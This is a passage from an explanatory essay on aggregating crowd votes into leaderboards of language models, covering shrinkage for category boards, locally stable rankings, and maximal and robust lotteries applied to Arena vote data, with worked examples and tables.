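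Whether to use a specialised board depends on how different the group is and how precisely the board measures it. Let τ be the typical difference between a model's true score in the group and its overall score, and let σ be the standard error of the group score. If the overall score is precise, it will usually be closer to the truth when σ is larger than τ. But a combination of the two is better than either:

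best estimate = overall score + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (group score − overall score)

Suppose τ is 20 points for German. The leader's interval of ±47 means a standard error of about 24 points, so its German result should get 41% of the weight. Another model on the board had 2,216 votes and an interval of ±14, so its German result would get 89% of the weight. HUMAINE used the same kind of shrinkage for age and politics. A platform could apply it to every category board so that a few lucky votes don't put a model first.

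With more boards, readers also have to decide which one to use. A German programmer could use the overall board, the German board or the software board, and these may rank models differently. A board for German software prompts would fit better but have far fewer votes. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people select topics and weight them by importance, then recalculates the ranking. A company making a tutoring app could leave out software development and give more weight to school subjects. Only ten practitioners tried the interface in a study, so there is little evidence yet on whether it leads to better choices.

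Companies can also take advantage of having several boards. Suppose five models are equally good and chance decides which comes first on each of 20 independent boards. Each model has a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of leading at least one board, and its maker could advertise that result. Real boards share many votes, so the chance would be lower, but it would still rise with each board added. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that unequal access to Arena's data already helps some companies tune their models to the site, and narrow boards would give them more targets. Readers can protect themselves by choosing a board that fits their work before seeing which model leads it.

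## Can one leaderboard represent groups that disagree?

One leaderboard can include a model that each large group likes near the top, but it can't show each group's own order. Haghtalab and colleagues try to produce such a ranking with a rule that keeps any large group from being shut out of the top places. Khalaf and colleagues replace the ranking with a mix of models that does reasonably well in every group. So far, both approaches have stronger theoretical support than empirical evidence.

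### Who is missing from the top three?

The two populations described earlier, in which users split 60–40 on every pair of six models, show what a better ranking would have to achieve. In the varied population, Bradley-Terry's top three models, a, b and c, are the favourites of 50%, 30% and 20% of users. In the divided population, the same top three leave out f, the favourite of the 40% camp.

Haghtalab and colleagues judge rankings by local stability. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model outside them, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k. The table applies this test to the divided population's Bradley-Terry ranking.

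| Top of the ranking | Users who prefer f to all of these | Limit | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 100% | Yes |
| a, b | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| a, b, c | 40% | 33% | No |
| a, b, c, d | 40% | 25% | No |
| a, b, c, d, e | 40% | 20% | No |

Moving f up to second place fixes every row, because each user's favourite is then in the top two. The original order already passes in the varied population.

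The idea comes from research on electing committees. Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017), in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, imagine an election for ten of 20 candidates in which 501 voters rank the candidates from 1 to 20 and 499 rank them from 20 to 1. If every winner must beat every loser by a majority, candidates 1 to 10 win, and the 499 voters get their ten least favourite candidates. A locally stable committee could include candidates 1 and 20 and any eight others. Aziz and colleagues recommend majority contests for shortlisting the strongest candidates and local stability for representing voters. The right standard for a leaderboard therefore depends on whether it is meant to shortlist the strongest models or to represent voters.

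Local stability is a modest requirement. The 40% camp needs only one good model in the top ten, not four. The rule also puts no meaningful constraint on first place, where the limit is 100%. Aziz and colleagues also consider a stricter limit of 1/(k + 1). For first place, this means that no rival may have majority support against the top model, which would rule out the earlier cases in which Bradley-Terry ranks a majority favourite second.

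### Noise alone would not cause a failure

A failure of local stability is better evidence of conflicting groups than cancelled votes or low coverage. Suppose each user has a personal ranking that comes from one shared set of Bradley-Terry scores plus random personal taste, as in the Gumbel example discussed earlier. The share of users who prefer an excluded model a to all of the top k is then

e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + Σ e^s(j)), summing over the top k models j

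Model a has a lower score than each of the top k, so this share is at most 1/(k + 1), which is below the limit of 1/k. The Bradley-Terry ranking would therefore pass at every k, even if users split 50–50 on every pair of models. It can fail only when users' preferences follow a pattern that a single set of scores can't describe, such as a division into two opposed camps.

A platform could run a simple version of this test by showing voters answers from the top three models and one excluded model, and asking them to pick the best of the four. In the divided population, 40% would choose f if it were the excluded model. With about 200 votes, the platform would have an even chance of showing that the true share is above one third. Arena can't measure this share directly from its current votes, because each one compares only two answers.

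### A perfectly stable list may not exist

Sometimes no choice of k models meets the 1/k limit. Aziz and colleagues constructed an example with 26 voters and seven places. In that example, an excluded model breaks the limit if four voters prefer it to all seven chosen models, because four is more than a seventh of 26.

Eight of the voters care mainly about models a and b. Four rank a first and b second, and the other four rank b first and a second. The list needs to include both models, because if either is left out, the four voters who rank it first will prefer it to everything on the list.

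The other 18 voters form three groups of six, each with its own three favourite models. Within a group, two voters rank their favourites x, y, z, two rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, x, y. If only x gets a place, four of the six prefer z to everything on the list. The same problem arises if only y or only z gets a place, so each group needs at least two of its three favourites on the list. The voters therefore need at least eight places, but there are only seven.

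For this reason, researchers look for approximate stability, which loosens the limit by a factor of γ, allowing up to γ/k of users to prefer an excluded model. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) proves that a committee with γ = 32 always exists under very general assumptions about voters' preferences. When voters rank the candidates, γ falls to 16.

### How the algorithm chooses models

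Haghtalab and colleagues adapt the method behind that proof so that it works with pairwise votes from a sample of users. To choose k models, it goes through these steps:

1. Find a lottery over sets of about k/2 models such that, for any single model, a random user prefers it to a randomly drawn set at most about 2/k of the time. A user judges a set by its best model.
2. Keep the set from the lottery that satisfies the most users. A user is satisfied if the set is at least as good for them as a random draw from the lottery at least a quarter of the time.
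3. Put the satisfied users aside and repeat the process for everyone else with half as many models.
4. Continue until the sets contain k models in total.

At least one set in every lottery leaves no more than about a quarter of users unsatisfied, so their number shrinks quickly.

The factor of 16 comes from adding up the limits for each round. A user who is satisfied in the first round but still prefers some excluded model to the chosen set must prefer that model to at least a quarter of the lottery's draws. The average user prefers it to at most 2/k of the draws, so at most four times that share of users, or 8/k, can prefer it to a quarter or more. Later rounds use smaller sets, which raises the limit, but they involve far fewer users.

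| Round | Users not yet satisfied | Models added | Users who may still prefer one excluded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | k/2 | 8/k |
| 2 | At most 25% | k/4 | 4/k |
| 3 | At most 6.25% | k/8 | 2/k |
| All rounds | – | k | 16/k |

This guarantee is too weak to matter for the top of a leaderboard. It allows all users to prefer an excluded model when k = 16, and half of them when k = 32. Estimating users' preferences from a limited number of votes raises the factor from 16 to about 19 or 39 in the two cases that Haghtalab and colleagues calculate. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) lowers the factor to about 9.8, but only when the full rankings are known.

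A leaderboard must also rank all the models so that the top k are acceptable for every k. One method from Haghtalab and colleagues chooses separate sets of one, two, four, eight and so on, then lists them in order of size, leaving out repeats. Every top k then contains a complete set at least a quarter as large as k. This makes the guarantee four times looser, at 64/k, so it is meaningless when k is 64 or less. Their other method adds one model at a time to serve the users who are still unsatisfied. It has no comparable guarantee but did slightly better in their tests.

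### More votes from each person

The number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly in proportion to k. In one simulated run with 20 models, the method that lists whole sets used 39,080 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons each and a maximum of 95. The one-at-a-time method used 74,150 users, but they made a median of only 5 comparisons each and a maximum of 45.

Arena's voters averaged fewer than three votes each in early 2024, so collecting even five from each would be an increase. The platform would also have to recognise returning voters and choose each new pair of models partly from their earlier answers, whereas it now draws pairs without regard to who is voting. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore can't run their algorithms on the Arena 140k dataset, and they leave the use of existing votes to future research.

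They also assume that each user would always choose the same model from a given pair, but real votes vary with the prompt and with chance. For example, a person who asks for both code and poems may cast votes that no single ranking can explain. The theory allows a "user" to mean a person with a particular task, but then one person can count as several users, and the platform has to know which votes belong to the same user.

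### A simulation based on Arena's categories

To compare their rankings with Bradley-Terry, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users. They took the top 20 models in the Arena 140k dataset and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each of its 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user belongs to one category and has a personal ranking that resembles the category's ranking. The probability of a personal ranking is proportional to

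φ^d

where d is the number of pairs of models that it puts in a different order from the category's ranking. A low φ makes users in the same category nearly identical, while a high φ makes them more varied. The middle columns of the table follow from this formula.

| φ | Average number of pairs reversed, out of 190 | Users who prefer a model to the next one in their category's ranking | Where Bradley-Terry fails |
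|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 91% | Top 4 and top 5 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 67% | Top 5 |
| 0.9 | 71 | 53% | Nowhere |

Both new rankings passed at every k in all three cases, which is far better than their guarantees promise.

The failures probably come from one model, an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranks first in the two categories with the most weight in the simulation, which contain 17% and 13% of users, but only sixth in the pooled ranking. Together, those users make up 30%, which is within the 33% limit for the top three but above the 25% limit for the top four and the 20% limit for the top five.

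Users in these two categories would lose little under the usual ranking, though, because their second choices, the final Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ChatGPT-4o, take the first two places in the pooled ranking. Local stability depends on how many people prefer an excluded model but not on how strongly, so missing out on a slightly better version of the same model counts as much as getting nothing useful.

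The simulation also turns small differences between models into firm preferences. At φ = 0.1, 91% of a category's users prefer each model to the next one down, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points. In Moondra and colleagues' global ranking, neighbouring models in the top ten are 8 points apart on average, enough to win about 51% of votes. The simulation comes closest to this at φ = 0.9, where Bradley-Terry had no failures. But votes can also be close because groups with firm preferences disagree, so the small gaps don't show that Bradley-Terry represents every group. The simulation shows that the global ranking would exclude a large group if users with the same kind of task had nearly identical tastes, but there is no direct evidence that Arena's users do.

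### Maximal lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues start from a maximal lottery, a mix of models that no rival beats on average. For each pair, they calculate a margin

M(i, j) = (w(i, j) − w(j, i)) / (w(i, j) + w(j, i))

where w(i, j) again counts i's wins against j. A model that wins 80% of votes has a margin of 0.6. If a lottery picks each model i with probability p(i), its win rate against a rival j is

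1/2 + 1/2 × Σ p(i) M(i, j), summing over all models i

A maximal lottery picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that a randomly chosen voter prefers the pick to any given rival at least 50% of the time, counting ties as half. Such a lottery always exists, even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, the maximal lottery is to play each option a third of the time.

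Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two language groups. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Every preference is 80–20. The best mix for the pooled votes depends on the share of English speakers:

| English speakers | Model 3's share of votes against model 1 | Weights of models 1, 2 and 3 |
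|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 40% | 56% | 45%, 9%, 45% |
| 49% | 51% | 49.5%, 1%, 49.5% |
| 51% | 49% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 44% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

With 40% English speakers, the pooled votes still form a cycle, and each model's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 0.6, 0.12 and 0.6 for models 1, 2 and 3. With 60% English speakers, model 1 beats both rivals and gets all the weight. Near the halfway point, a tiny change in who votes moves model 3 from almost half of the lottery to none of it. The Bradley-Terry order is 1, 2, 3 at both 40% and 60%, so in this respect it is more stable than the lottery.

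Maximal lotteries have an advantage when companies enter several versions of a model. An exact copy shares the original's weight and leaves every other model's weight unchanged. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, adding a copy can push one rival above another.

But a maximal lottery doesn't protect minorities. If one model beats every rival by a majority, it gets all the weight, even if 49% of people would rather use something else. In both 60–40 populations, the lottery always chooses model a. It uses the same pairwise shares as Bradley-Terry, so it can't distinguish the two populations either.

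### Robust lotteries

A robust lottery uses separate votes from each group and allows for changes in the groups' sizes. The analyst chooses a radius ρ between 0 and 1, the largest share of the total weight that could move between groups. The method then finds the mix of models with the highest win rate against its toughest rival under the least favourable weights that ρ allows. At ρ = 0, this is the maximal lottery for the pooled votes. At ρ = 1, it is the mix with the highest such win rate in its worst group, however small that group is.

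In the English and Spanish example, the robust lottery at ρ = 1 picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third of the time. Each cell below gives a mix's win rate against its toughest rival in that language:

| Choice | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 only | 50% | 20% |
| 45%, 9%, 45% mix | 34% | 39% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |

A single model can't score above 50% here, because each model is also compared with itself. Model 3 gets no weight in the robust lottery, although Spanish speakers prefer it to model 1. Model 2 is more useful because it beats model 3 in both languages.

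In the example, this protection raises the worst result for Spanish speakers by 20 points compared with always using model 1, but it lowers the worst result for English speakers by 10 points. If 90% of users spoke English, many people would think the loss outweighed the gain.

### Results on Arena votes

Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to their 23 models and four languages from the Arena 140k dataset. The maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their January 2026 draft, the robust lottery gave the following weights at ρ = 1. Prices are per million input tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

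| Model | Weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.3% | $1.25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29.7% | $0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 27.4% | $0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | $15.00 |

This mix costs about $1.61 per million tokens on average, and Opus 4 accounts for more than 60% of that despite its small weight. The analyst can also set a budget by adding a limit on the average price, and a standard linear program then finds the best mix within it.

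The mix raised the win rate on new votes in the weakest languages, as described earlier, but slightly lowered it in the languages where the mix did best. Win rates ranged from roughly 30% to 44%, all below the theoretical maximum of 50%. The researchers found the same pattern when they grouped HUMAINE's voters by ethnicity and when they looked at votes on AI systems that search the web.

The robust lottery's results on new votes were also more predictable. At ρ = 1, its score dropped by about 2 percentage points on new votes, compared with about 6 points for the maximal lottery. A maximal lottery scores exactly 50% on the votes used to choose it, so the 6-point drop implies a score of about 44% on new votes.

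The smaller drop is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that language groups have different tastes. A mix of models depends less on any one model's luck, so the drop could shrink even if all voters were alike. Repeating the experiment with randomly shuffled language labels would help separate the two explanations. If the worst random group improved as much as the worst language group, the gain would come from averaging out luck rather than from serving different preferences.

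### A lottery is not a ranking

A lottery doesn't show which model is third or how far behind it is. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly produce a leaderboard, though other researchers have extended lotteries to rankings. An analyst could treat the models with positive weight as the top tier, remove them, and calculate a new lottery for the rest.

Few people would want to use the weights as probabilities for picking a model at random. A company that sends requests to several models could do so, but the style of answer its customers get would change from one request to the next. Someone who already has a favourite model has no reason to pick at random. In the divided population, offering both a and f would give all users their favourite every time, compared with half the time if a coin flip decided.

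The models in a robust lottery are therefore more useful as a shortlist to try than as a set to choose from at random. The weights still need careful interpretation, because a model can receive weight for beating a strong rival without being anyone's favourite. In the English and Spanish example, Model 2 gets a third of the weight even though neither group as a whole ranks it first.

### Who chooses the groups?

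A robust lottery protects only the groups that the analyst names. English accounts for about 71% of the votes in Khalaf and colleagues' Arena data, which the method treats as one group. If a third of English speakers want short answers and the rest want long ones, dividing voters by language does not protect the minority. Grouping the same votes by age or task could produce a different lottery.

Naming more groups doesn't solve this. At ρ = 1, adding a group can't raise the guaranteed win rate, because the mix has one more group to satisfy. Results from smaller groups are also less reliable. The 2,565 Chinese votes average about ten per pair of models, so each pair's result has a margin of error of around 31 percentage points. A method that concentrates on the worst group can easily pick one whose win rate is lowest by chance.

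Khalaf and colleagues add imaginary wins to each pair, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also derive a formula for choosing the radius ρ from the number of votes. With their Arena data, it gives a value of only about 0.025 at 95% confidence. The formula allows for errors in the estimated group sizes but treats each group's preferences as known.

A larger radius needs a forecast or a value judgement to justify it. The fall in Arena's English share described earlier was about 25 percentage points, so a radius of about 0.25 would be reasonable for a leaderboard that should withstand another change of that size. Setting ρ to 1 reflects a value judgement that the smallest named group matters as much as the largest.

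Local stability doesn't require a platform to name groups, because any 1/k of users can count as one, whatever they have in common. But the choice of k, the length of the list, is still arbitrary, and a group of 15% can demand a place in the top ten but not in the top five. Whichever method a platform uses, it should publish these choices before it calculates the results. Otherwise, it could try several ways of dividing voters and keep the one that favours a particular model.
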